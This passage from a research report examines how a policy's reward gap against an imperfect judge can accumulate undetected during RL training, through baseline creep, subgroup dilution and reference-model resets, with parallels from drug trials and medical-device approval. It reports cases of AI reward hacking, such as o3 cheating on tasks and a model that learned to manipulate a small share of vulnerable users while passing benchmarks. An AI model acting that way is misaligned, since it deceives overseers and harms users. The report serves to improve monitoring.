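In the worked example, the steps share a direction because training favors outputs the judge passes. The judge's score is on average 0.25 above the human score for outputs it passes and 0.25 below for outputs it fails. Moving one percentage point of outputs from the second group to the first therefore raises the gap by 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005. Each update raises the gap as long as the judge makes the same kinds of error. The gap would stop growing at 0.25, when the judge passes everything, unless the policy found outputs on which the judge is wrong more often.

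Evidence from model weights supports the idea of a consistent push. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's path during reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. For over 70% of the weights, the line explained more than 70% of the variance. The log-probabilities that the models gave to words in a fixed set of texts also changed almost linearly. The pattern held in 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

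They attribute this to noise in the reward. Training rewards every word that led to a correct final answer, including the mistakes, and penalizes good steps along with bad ones when the answer is wrong. Over many outputs these errors largely cancel, leaving a push towards patterns common in successful answers. They also prove that GRPO's updates stay close to one fixed direction as long as the weights stay close to their starting values.

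A straight-line fit can exaggerate the evidence for steady drift, because random steps also produce apparent trends. A random walk fitted against time has an average R² of roughly 0.4. The reported value for supervised fine-tuning is about the same, but the higher values for reinforcement learning suggest drift in a consistent direction.

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) reduced the change in each weight matrix during reinforcement learning to its largest component. This component alone recovered about 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance, and its early path predicted its later state with an average error below 5%. Neither result held for supervised fine-tuning. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) uses the same regularity to save computation by fitting a straight line to early checkpoints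 and extrapolating to later weights.

This evidence is indirect because these studies mostly used tasks with checkable answers, where the reward is close to what people want, and they measured weights and outputs rather than a reward gap. They make steady accumulation plausible but don't show that a judge's errors accumulate steadily.

The direction can also change when a policy finds an exploit. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. In a clean run, the main directions of weight change at steps 20 and 80 had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. In a run that exploited the loophole, the similarity was about 0.2 lower. Restricting updates to directions learned from clean data kept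 the true reward above 0.5 after two passes through the data, while ordinary training ended at zero.

The result is preliminary, and it doesn't show slow drift, because the policy began using the loophole within about 50 steps of ordinary training. It is still evidence against a single fixed direction in the weights, but the gap can keep growing without one. For example, if a policy first learns to write longer answers and then to praise itself, its weights may move in two quite different directions while both habits widen the gap.

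### What a limit on each step guarantees

For averages, a limit on every step also limits the total. By the triangle inequality,

|G(N) − G(0)| ≤ |G(1) − G(0)| + |G(2) − G(1)| + … + |G(N) − G(N−1)|

The two sides are equal when all the steps go the same way, as in the worked example, where 40 steps of 0.005 add up to 0.20. But the team doesn't know the true steps, only that no measured rise exceeded 0.106. This limits the total measured rise to 40 × 0.106 = 4.24. Since the gap can never exceed 1, passing all 40 checks doesn't rule out a gap of any possible size.

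KL divergence gives an even weaker guarantee, because it does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose one feature of the outputs, such as length, follows a bell curve whose centre moves while its width stays constant. If the centre moves by m standard deviations, the KL divergence between the old and new curves is m²/2 nats.

A shift of 0.1 standard deviations gives a divergence of 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats (unrelated to the 0.005 step in the reward gap), and the two curves still share 96% of their area. After 20 such shifts in one direction, the centre has moved by 2 standard deviations. The divergence from the starting curve is then 2²/2 = 2 nats, and the curves share only 32% of their area. Adding up the divergences of the 20 steps gives 0.1 nats, a twentieth of the actual divergence.

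The divergence behaves like a squared distance, so N equal steps in the same direction produce N² times the divergence of one step. Forty steps would give 8 nats. If each of the 20 shifts moved a different, independent feature, their divergences would add up to exactly 0.1 nats. Adding up the small divergences therefore gives an accurate total for unrelated changes but a far too low one for changes that reinforce each other.

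*Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact limit on the total divergence from two steps between bell-curve distributions of any dimension, including changes in width. Two small steps of size ε can produce a total of about 4ε, as the N² rule predicts. With larger steps, the total can exceed 4ε. Two steps of 0.1 nats can produce 0.50 nats, and two of 1 nat can produce 8.14. Other researchers had already used an earlier, looser bound of 8ε to extend a reinforcement learning safety guarantee from one step to several.

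The square root of the divergence is a useful scale for real training too, even though a language model's outputs do not follow a bell curve. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. On that scale, the 20 small shifts together cover 20 times the distance of one, and a limit of 0.005 nats between neighbouring checkpoints would allow every one of them.

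### How an average dilutes a change in a subgroup

So far we have assumed that the gap grows evenly across all outputs. If it instead grows by d only in a subgroup that makes up a share s of the outputs, the overall average gap rises by s × d.

Suppose that 5% of the prompts in the worked example ask for medical advice, and the gap on those prompts jumps by 0.40 between two checkpoints. The average rises by 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, which is less than the standard error of a single measurement, and the chance of an alarm at that checkpoint is below 1%. The gap on any subgroup smaller than about a tenth of the outputs could even go from 0 to 1, meaning the judge passes every output and people fail every one, and the average would still rise by less than the threshold of 0.106.

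Looking at the medical prompts separately helps only if there are enough of them. A sample of 400 contains about 20, and the standard error of a comparison between two groups of 20 is 0.16. A threshold of three standard errors is then 0.47, so the team would catch the jump of 0.40 only about a third of the time. With 100 medical outputs per checkpoint, it would almost always catch the jump. But if the same rise came in 40 equal steps of 0.01, the team would need 45,000 medical outputs per checkpoint to have an even chance of flagging any given step.

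Such concentration occurs in practice. OpenAI's goblins, for example, came mostly from one optional personality. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports a starker case. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on one set of tasks and in 39 of 128 runs on another. Those 39 included all 21 runs of a single task. Across both sets, o3 cheated in 3.9% of runs. Had it never cheated on that one task, the rate would have been 2.1%.

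Training can also produce this concentration by itself. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on approval from simulated users who sought support for harmful wishes, such as returning to drug use (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Only 2% of these users would reward encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, but still gave the other 98% appropriate advice. Even if its behaviour towards the 2% changed completely, an average over all users on a scale from 0 to 1 would move by at most 0.02.

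This model scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Dilution is only part of the reason, because models trained only on approval from exploitable users often showed no change on those benchmarks either. The benchmark prompts probably lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. Another language model could tell the harmful answers from the harmless ones when it read conversations like those in training.

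## What happens when each checkpoint is compared with the one before it?

A team that compares each checkpoint with the one before it learns how fast the reward gap is growing but not how large it has become. Each checkpoint becomes the baseline for the next, so earlier drift drops out of the comparison (baseline creep). Comparing each checkpoint with the starting policy avoids this problem, but a policy that improves and then gets worse can lose most of its gains and still compare well with the starting policy.

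### Four baselines in the worked example

In the worked example, the gap grows by 0.005 per checkpoint, and people score 400 outputs at each one. When each checkpoint is compared with the one before it, the threshold is 0.106, and about 92% of runs end without an alarm.

Suppose the team instead compares every checkpoint with the starting policy, and has measured the starting gap so precisely that its error hardly matters. Only the new measurement adds noise, so the three-standard-error threshold falls to 3 × 0.025 = 0.075. The mean gap reaches this threshold at checkpoint 15, but noise can push a measurement over it sooner, and the alarm is more likely than not to have gone off by checkpoint 11. If there is no drift, the chance of a false alarm over 40 checks is still about 5%.

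Measuring the origin precisely takes extra work only once. Scoring 10,000 outputs at a minute each would take people about 167 hours and give the starting gap a standard error of 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005. By comparison, an even chance of flagging a single step would require 3,000 hours of scoring per checkpoint. If the team scored only 400 outputs at the start, the threshold would go back up to 0.106, and the mean gap would not pass it until checkpoint 22. An error in the origin also affects every later comparison. If the team measured the starting gap 0.025 too high, detection would be delayed by another five checkpoints.

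A moving average is a compromise between these two baselines. After each checkpoint, the team updates the baseline B with the newly measured gap G:

B(t) = (1 − w) × B(t−1) + w × G(t)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the baseline follows the policy. Let D(t) be the difference between the new gap and the baseline before its update, G(t) − B(t−1). By the next comparison, a steady drift has raised the gap by d, while the update has raised the baseline by w × D(t). Therefore

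D(t+1) = (1 − w) × D(t) + d

The difference stops growing at D = d/w, when the two movements are equal. If w is 1, the baseline is the previous checkpoint and the difference is d. If w is 0, the baseline stays at the origin and the difference keeps growing.

For any weight above zero, a drift stays below the threshold θ on average if d is less than w × θ. This condition does not depend on the length of the run, so the total drift can be as large as the scale allows.

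With w = 0.2, the difference in the worked example levels off at 0.005/0.2 = 0.025. The threshold is 0.079, slightly higher than for a precise origin because the moving average contains some noise. If the drift were 0.015 per checkpoint, three times the rate in the example, the difference would level off at 0.075 on average, still below the threshold, while the drift would add 0.60 to the gap over 40 checkpoints.

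Noise on top of the average lag would still set off an alarm in about half of all 40-checkpoint runs. But a team that investigated by scoring more outputs against the same baseline would find a difference of only 0.025, and might dismiss the alarm as noise. Scoring more outputs at every checkpoint without lowering the threshold would make alarms rarer.

With a smaller weight, w = 0.05, the mean difference does pass the threshold, at checkpoint 28. It still stays below the threshold for drifts slower than about 0.004 per checkpoint.

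The fourth option is to compare each new checkpoint with every version the team has already approved. These versions include the origin, which reveals the total drift, and the best version so far. The drawback is the number of comparisons, which reaches 820 after 40 checkpoints. Dividing a 5% chance of a false alarm equally among them would raise the threshold to 0.136, and the mean gap would pass it at checkpoint 28. This division is stricter than necessary because the comparisons share much of their data.

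| Baseline | Average difference at checkpoint 40 | Threshold | Chance of an alarm by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous checkpoint | 0.005 | 0.106 | 8% |
| Moving average (w = 0.2) | 0.025 | 0.079 | About 50% |
| Origin, measured precisely | 0.20 | 0.075 | Nearly 100% |
| All approved versions | 0.20 from the oldest | 0.136 | Over 99% |

### Bio-creep in drug trials

Medical statisticians call the same problem *bio-creep*. It arises in non-inferiority trials, which compare a new drug with an existing one instead of a placebo. A trial succeeds if it shows that the new drug is not worse than the existing one by more than a chosen margin. If the new drug then becomes the comparison for the next trial, each generation of drugs can be slightly worse than the last.

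Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, considers an antibiotic that cures 80% of patients. In a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 15 percentage points and 300 patients, a new antibiotic can pass even if its observed cure rate is 5.9 points lower. A new antibiotic with a true cure rate of 70% has an 18% chance of passing. Fleming warns that two or three generations of such trials could bring ineffective drugs to market.

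His main example is a series of antifungal drugs for patients with fever and a shortage of white blood cells. The first drug won approval based on trials with fewer than 100 patients. In a later trial, the second drug matched it, and both succeeded in 49% of patients. The third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for the second. In 2001, an advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration found this evidence inadequate. With a margin of 15 points, voriconazole would have passed, and an even weaker drug could then have passed when compared with it.

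The second drug's success rate differed greatly between the two trials, partly because the trials defined persistent fever differently. This resembles a change in the human standard during training.

Fleming also points to ear infections, sinusitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. The FDA approved more than a dozen antibiotics for each condition after generations of non-inferiority trials, and he argues that some of these drugs may not help patients. He does not measure a decline from one generation to the next, so this is a warning about the method, not direct evidence of bio-creep.

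*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated chains of 11 trials to estimate how often this would happen, with 1,000 chains for each combination of settings. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and each of the next ten compared a new drug with the current standard. A new drug passed if the data showed that it kept at least half of the standard's effect. In the main simulations, a drug that passed became the new standard only if its estimated effect was also larger than the current standard's, which should slow any decline.

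Bio-creep was rare as long as each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. Even in small trials, which ended after 100 deaths or other events, at most 6.0% of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug. In six of the nine settings, fewer than 1% did. A drug counted as ineffective if placebo patients had events at no more than 1.1 times the rate of treated patients. For the first drug in each chain, the ratio was 1.5.

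Failures became more common when the share of patients in whom the drugs worked fell from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. An ineffective drug was then approved in up to 16.3% of chains. Larger trials helped less than before, and the rate was still up to 10.2% with 500 events per trial.

The results also depended on where the new drugs came from. In most of the simulations, the researchers drew them from a fixed population, so a weak standard did not lead to weaker candidates. In one set, they centred the new drugs' effects on the current standard's effect or somewhat below it. That set is closer to model training, where each checkpoint starts from the one before.

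When the candidates varied little and were slightly weaker than the standard on average, 23.3% of chains approved an ineffective drug, compared with none when candidates came from a comparable fixed population. The rate reached 44.0% when the analysis ignored uncertainty in the standard's estimated effect. But when candidates varied widely, centring them on the standard made failures less common, presumably because large improvements could accumulate too. The share of responsive patients was also shrinking in all of these simulations, so the rates don't reflect the choice of candidates alone.

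Chains that went wrong tended to begin with an overestimate. In one setting, the first drug's estimated ratio averaged about 1.9 in the 19 chains that approved an ineffective drug and 1.7 in the others, although the true value was at most 1.5. This is another reason to measure the origin precisely, since an error there can carry through every later comparison.

*A victim of its own progress* (2026) warns of bio-creep in trials of migraine drugs and recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials. Patients who switch treatments during a trial make the problem worse, because the two groups then look more alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch, the chance of wrongly accepting a drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

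### Approval rules for medical software

Developers can change software much faster than drug makers can change drugs, which gives small losses more chances to add up. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated what would happen if a fixed rule approved updates automatically. The FDA had recently proposed letting companies update medical AI under a plan agreed in advance, but had not specified how to decide which updates to accept under such a plan.

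The simulated software sorted patients into those with a disease and those without it. The researchers measured its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 0.05 and at least one improved. They ran each simulation 50 times and compared six rules:

- Never update the first version.
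- Approve every update.
- Compare each update with the first version only.
- Compare it with the last approved version only.
- Compare it with all approved versions, while limiting the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points.
- Do the same, but allow more risk after each proven improvement.

For the last two rules, an approval is bad if the version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. The two rules gave similar results, so the table includes only the stricter one. The table shows sensitivity in four simulations, and specificity followed much the same pattern.

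| Approval rule | Steady decline, final value | Rise then fluctuation, final value | More training data, average over run | Large improvements, average over run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 0.711 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| First version only | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 | 0.779 |
| Last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 | 0.771 |
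| All approved versions | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.753 |

In the first simulation, the developer proposed gradually worse versions over 200 time points. Each version lowered one measure by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, alternating which one fell. No single update lowered either measure by more than the 0.05 margin, but two in a row left both measures 0.0125 lower.

When the rule compared each proposal only with the last approved version, it approved about nine updates on average. Sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715, more than the margin was supposed to allow. When the rule compared each proposal with all approved versions, it approved about one update and sensitivity stayed at 0.778. Comparing with the first version alone did equally well, at 0.779, which seems to support the simple remedy of always using the first version as the baseline.

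The second simulation gave the opposite result. Proposed versions improved for 15 time points, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten. The rule that compared proposals only with the first version ended at a sensitivity of 0.749, against 0.801 for the rule that compared them with the last approved version. The first version scored only 0.697, so once the software had improved, the first-version rule could accept a much worse version that still compared well with the first. That rule approved about 43 versions over 100 time points, and its average sensitivity over the run was 0.766, barely higher than the 0.762 from approving everything.

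Model training can follow the same path. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the gold score followed the curve R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The score starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls. By this formula, it returns to zero e times (about 2.7 times) as far from the start as the peak, whatever the values of α and β. If the curve holds that far, a team that compared each gold score only with the starting score would measure an improvement throughout that decline.

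The reward gap avoids this problem as long as it only grows, so a team can compare the gap with its value at the origin and compare the human average with that of the best earlier checkpoint. That checkpoint's average is usually an overestimate because it is the highest of many noisy measurements, so people should score fresh outputs from the checkpoint before it becomes a baseline.

### What stricter rules cost when updates are good

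Strict rules mostly delayed good updates in these simulations. In the third simulation, the developer retrained the same type of model on a growing dataset over 40 time points, and every rule that allowed updates led to a final sensitivity above 0.95. When an improvement was too small to pass a rule, a larger one could pass later.

The delay still affected patients. Average sensitivity over the run was 0.922 when the rule approved every update, 0.840 when it compared each update with the last approved version, and 0.825 when it compared each update with all approved versions. Most of the loss in sensitivity therefore came from testing updates at all, rather than from comparing them with more versions.

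The researchers designed the fourth simulation to be harder for strict rules. Each proposal improved both measures by 4% over the current version, so waiting did not produce an easier case. Over 20 time points, the average was 0.790 with no testing, 0.771 with the last-approved rule and 0.753 with the all-approved rule. The extra comparisons therefore lowered the average by about as much as the basic test did. Feng and colleagues write that the final versions under two of the rules differed by 4%, but their results table gives the same final sensitivity for both, 0.802, so the delay is the only clear drawback.

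Comparing a proposal with all approved versions can also fail when the ranking of versions changes over time. In a fifth simulation, proposals were worse than the current version on average but looked better at certain times. The strict rule approved some of them, and its average sensitivity was 0.687, compared with 0.712 for never updating. A training team can avoid one cause of these ranking changes by testing every checkpoint on the same prompts, though people's standards may still shift.

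The researchers conclude that their two strict rules cannot control errors indefinitely without greatly reducing average performance. As a possible alternative to full automation, they suggest a thorough expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

In a follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) argues that the best approval rule depends on how stable the data are and how good the proposed updates tend to be. As results come in, Feng's method adjusts how readily it approves updates, and it can withhold predictions when no version looks reliable. Its guarantee limits the average error over the whole period and assumes that the patient population changes by only a limited amount at each step.

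### Moving and fixed baselines in device regulation

Regulators have used moving baselines for decades. Under the US 510(k) procedure, a company can bring a medical device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way.

*Left to Their Own Devices* calls the result "predicate creep". In 1995, the FDA cleared a kit that tests for illicit drugs. The kit became the predicate for software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders, which the FDA cleared in 2005. That software became the predicate for a 2008 test that identifies where in the body a cancer began. All three used a computer to compare samples with a database, but they served very different medical purposes.

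Such chains can be long. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the predicates of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The median mesh had 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations. These figures show how far a device can be from its earliest predicate, but not whether the newer meshes were worse.

Since December 2022, the U.S. Code has set a fixed baseline for devices that change under a plan agreed in advance. A company can use only the version from before the planned changes as a predicate. China's regulator also keeps the baseline fixed between registrations. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026), a company that retrains its software on new data must make a new submission if performance differs significantly from the last registered version. Minor updates don't change this baseline,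 so if they all shift performance in the same direction, they should eventually add up to a difference large enough to require a submission.

In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed baseline by repeatedly retraining a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared each version's sensitivity with the first version's, which was 0.723, and allowed a fall of up to 0.015. They also set a hard minimum of 0.66. After they deliberately mixed in data from another hospital, sensitivity was 0.702. This was above the minimum but 0.021 below the first version, so the system sent the model for clinical review. The next model nevertheless received approval with a sensitivity of 0.697, so the comparison did not stop every fall larger than 0.015.

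The version just before the reviewed one had a sensitivity of 0.809. Sensitivity therefore fell by 0.107, about five times the drop measured against the fixed baseline. Some of this fall was a trade-off for higher specificity, which rose from 0.881 to 0.950. Only a comparison with the previous version would have measured the whole fall in sensitivity.

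## Does resetting the reference model during training let drift accumulate?

Repeatedly resetting the reference can let a policy move much further from its starting point than a fixed reference with an equally strong penalty would. But moving further doesn't necessarily widen the reward gap. In the most direct experiments, resets usually helped on summarisation but not on general instructions, and both results come from automated judges rather than people.

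### How small stages add up

Many developers limit how far a policy can move by subtracting a penalty from its reward. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is usually the model at the start of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective gives each output y, with reward r(y), a probability proportional to

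(reference's probability of y) × exp(r(y)/β)

In the worked example, if all prompts are alike, the best policy multiplies the odds of a pass by exp(1/β) and changes nothing else. The reward gap therefore still grows half as fast as the judge's pass rate. With β = 4, the judge's pass rate rises from 50% to 56% and the reward gap reaches 0.03. With a fixed reference, more training would change neither number.

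A policy identical to the reference incurs no penalty, so the best policy must gain at least as much reward as it loses to the penalty. Its KL divergence from the reference therefore can't exceed the gain in reward divided by β. For rewards between 0 and 1, that limit is 1/β, or 0.25 nats here.

Resetting the reference model replaces it with a recent checkpoint. The penalty drops to zero, so the next stage can multiply the odds by exp(1/β) again. After k stages that each reach their best policy, the odds have grown by a factor of exp(k/β), the same as in a single stage with a penalty coefficient of β/k. The limit on divergence from the starting model becomes k/β, so it grows with every reset.

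| Stages completed (β = 4) | Judge's pass rate | Reward gap | KL from current reference | KL from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 0.03 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.06 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 73% | 0.12 | 0.006 | 0.111 |
| 8 | 88% | 0.19 | 0.003 | 0.328 |

The divergences of the eight stages add up to only 0.047 nats, a seventh of the divergence from the starting model, because small shifts in the same direction produce more divergence together than the sum of their separate divergences.

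A fixed reference with β = 0.5 would produce the same policy as the eight stages. In this idealised case, resetting the reference amounts to gradually weakening the penalty, and the gap depends only on how far the judge's pass rate has risen. Real training rarely reaches the best policy at each stage, so the result can also depend on the sequence of stages.

### Why developers reset the reference

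A fixed reference model can limit progress in a long training run. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU hours. Their KL penalty was weak (β = 0.0001), but they observed that it could still come to dominate the training objective and shrink the policy's updates. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they reset the reference and cleared the optimizer's state, the running averages of past gradients that help determine each update.

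Scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply when the first of the eight runs was extended without a reset. After a reset, training with the same settings improved validation scores again. The final model beat the original by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles, although part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format.

The researchers reset the reference and the optimizer together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of either. Later runs also changed the data, the reward and the number of outputs per prompt. Because programs checked the answers, the experiment is weak evidence about what resets do when a judge makes mistakes.

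*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for resets. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives a best response at least once in six attempts on average. Training with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, raises the average reward at every step but first drives the probability of the best response close to zero. Recovering it takes exponentially many steps.

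A penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this. It has to be weak, or the policy could never approach the maximum reward, and a weak penalty also allows the collapse. Resets make a strong penalty workable, because each stage has to achieve only a small improvement. If every stage reaches its best policy, the shortfall from the maximum reward after t stages is at most

β × log(C) / t

where C is the average number of attempts the starting model needs to produce a best response. With C = 6 and β = 1, ten stages bring the policy within 0.18 of the maximum. A similar guarantee holds when each stage comes close enough to its best policy, but the full results for practical algorithms cover only a simplified model that learns weights on fixed features.

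In this theory, the best response is the one with the highest training reward. In the worked example, reward is highest when the judge passes everything, and the reward gap is then 0.25. The theorem therefore shows that resets can efficiently take a policy to that point, which is desirable only if the judge is right.

The question matters for large models too. According to Huang, Jiang and colleagues, DeepSeek reset the reference model during training, and the developers of Kimi K1.5 and K2 used an algorithm that updates it as training proceeds.

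### Resets with an imperfect proxy

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested resets with a proxy reward that could be wrong. Their policies summarised Reddit posts. As in the study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a "gold" reward model stood in for people and labelled the proxies' training data, here 278,496 pairs of summaries. The researchers reset the reference every 200 steps.

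The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one.

| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets improved three of the four policies by 8 to 16 points and made almost no difference to the fourth. For the Pythia models, the researchers tried values of β from 0.03 to 0.10 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets.

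Using a weaker penalty with a fixed reference did not produce the same benefit as resets. The researchers compared a fixed reference at β = 0.06 with resets at β = 0.3, which in theory should lead to the same policy after about five stages. By step 1,200, the proxy scores were similar, but the gold score was significantly higher with resets. This is the most direct evidence that resets can narrow the difference between a proxy and a better measure of quality. Gradually lowering β while keeping the original reference also helped, but less than resets did.

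To find out why, the researchers sampled pairs of summaries during training and measured how well the proxy predicted which one the gold model would score higher. Its predictions improved late in each stage, after the reward had levelled off. At the same time, the reward became less sensitive to small changes in the policy's weights. They argue that a narrow peak in the proxy reward is more likely to reflect a flaw in the proxy than real quality, and that long stages move the policy away from such peaks. After a reset, the next stage starts where the proxy is more accurate.

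If this explanation is right, the timing of resets matters. Huang, Jiang and colleagues generally got better results with longer stages, but they note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps between updates of the model that generates the training outputs. Resets that frequent might not have the same benefit.

The advantage disappeared in a second set of experiments on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference labels and judged the final answers. The three sizes of Qwen2.5 had win rates of 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with a fixed reference, and 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with resets.

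Ackermann and colleagues also trained the middle-sized model from three different starting models, each with its own reward model. Resets lowered the win rate by 2.8 and 0.5 points in two cases and raised it by 3.9 points in the third, which had the most accurate reward model. Three cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but the results are consistent with resets being riskier when the reward model is less accurate. The researchers ran training for at most 1,000 steps and stopped early based on the win rate during training, so harm that develops late had little chance to appear.

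### Why some developers keep the starting model as an anchor

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide based on runs with one or a few GPUs, describes a failure that resets could worsen. The reward keeps rising and the divergence from the reference grows without limit, while scores on a held-out test fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. Verma warns that resetting the reference weakens the policy's tie to the base model's abilities, and prefers keeping the base model as the reference, setting β to at least 0.001 and stopping earlier if necessary. The guide does recommend resetting about every 100 steps for algorithms built around a moving reference, so the warning doesn't apply to every algorithm.

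The risk is easier to see in image generation. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward for rendering legible text. Their method compares the policy with a reference that continually moves towards it. When the reference moved quickly, the reward rose faster, but the divergence from the original model became unstable. The policy eventually produced plain text on flat backgrounds, which satisfied the reward but left out the rest of the scene.

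The researchers slowed the moving reference and added a second penalty for departing from the original model. They made this penalty stronger for images with high rewards, where they expected the policy to exploit flaws in the reward. Legibility rose from 0.59 in the original model to 0.92, while the score on ImageReward, a measure of human preference that the model was not trained on, stayed at 0.87. DiffusionNFT, another method with a moving reference, reached 0.97 for legibility but only −0.81 on ImageReward.

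The two methods also differ in other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the extra penalty. Flow-GRPO, an older method, provides a cleaner comparison. On a task that rewards correct arrangements of objects, it scored 0.95 both with and without a KL penalty, but its ImageReward was 1.03 with the penalty and 0.44 without it. This supports having an anchor, although it doesn't test resets.

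Zhu and colleagues used the guided version of the original model as the anchor. Guidance strengthens the influence of the prompt. Without it, the original model produced worse images, and the penalty could have pulled the policy towards them.

A weak starting model may cause a similar problem in language models. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with checkable answers until its validation score peaked, then continued from that checkpoint. Performance fell rapidly when they penalised divergence from the base model, so they reset the reference once, to the best checkpoint. With the new reference, penalty weights (β) up to 0.1 only delayed the decline, and β = 1 prevented learning.

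### Distance from the start and harm

A policy has to move away from the starting model to improve, and policies at the same distance can do very different amounts of harm. In the worked example, the policy after eight stages is 0.33 nats from the starting model and has a reward gap of 0.19. If people agreed with all the judge's decisions, a policy at the same distance would have no gap.

Moving far from the initial model can still do harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes experiments in which a model's forgetting of earlier tasks correlated closely with its KL divergence from the initial model (R² = 0.96). The pattern held for several kinds of reinforcement learning and supervised training. Forgetting is a different harm from a growing reward gap, since a policy can lose an old skill without the judge overrating its outputs.

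A policy can also be seriously damaged while its divergence from the reference stays small. The usual KL penalty is large when a policy produces outputs that are rare for the reference, but it grows little when the policy stops producing most of the reference's outputs. If a policy keeps only 1% of the reference's outputs, by probability, and produces them in the same proportions as before, its divergence is only log(100), or 4.6 nats.

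Huang, Wu and colleagues found signs of this problem. Stronger penalties greatly reduced the divergence they penalised, but had much less effect on the divergence in the opposite direction, which is sensitive to lost outputs. The researchers responded by adding a correct answer from the reference model to each group of training outputs.

### Resetting the reference without resetting the measurement

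The two sides conflict less than they seem to, because a team can reset the *training reference* while keeping the *measurement baseline* fixed. The training reference is the model in the KL penalty, and it affects what the policy learns. The measurement baseline is the earlier checkpoint with which the team compares scores from people and judges.

In the example with β = 4, if the team moves the measurement baseline along with the training reference after each of the eight stages, the gap never grows by more than 0.031 between measurements. The alarm threshold is 0.106, so this growth goes undetected in more than 90% of runs.

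If the team instead keeps a precisely measured starting gap as its baseline, the average gap passes the 0.075 threshold by the end of the third stage, even though the team resets the training reference each time.

Training charts need the same separation. After each reset, the logged KL divergence restarts from zero. In the example, it reaches only 0.003 in the last stage, while the divergence from the starting model is about a hundred times larger. The chart would not show the growth that Verma treats as a warning. A team can avoid this by keeping the starting model and calculating the probability that model assigns to a sample of the policy's outputs. This requires no human labels, but it measures distance rather than harm, so human audits are still needed.

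A team could also use two training references, as Zhu and colleagues did. A strong penalty towards a recent checkpoint keeps each stage stable, while a weaker one towards the starting model restores a limit on total divergence. The weaker penalty would also limit useful improvements, which the NVIDIA team wanted to avoid.

### An experiment with human scores

Researchers could test whether resets raise or lower the human-measured gap by training policies from the same starting model against the same judge in three ways: with a fixed reference, with resets, and with resets plus a weak penalty towards the starting model. They would need to tune β separately for each method and treat the optimizer's state the same way in all three. The runs should continue well after the judge's score levels off, and people should score fresh outputs during training without knowing which method produced them.

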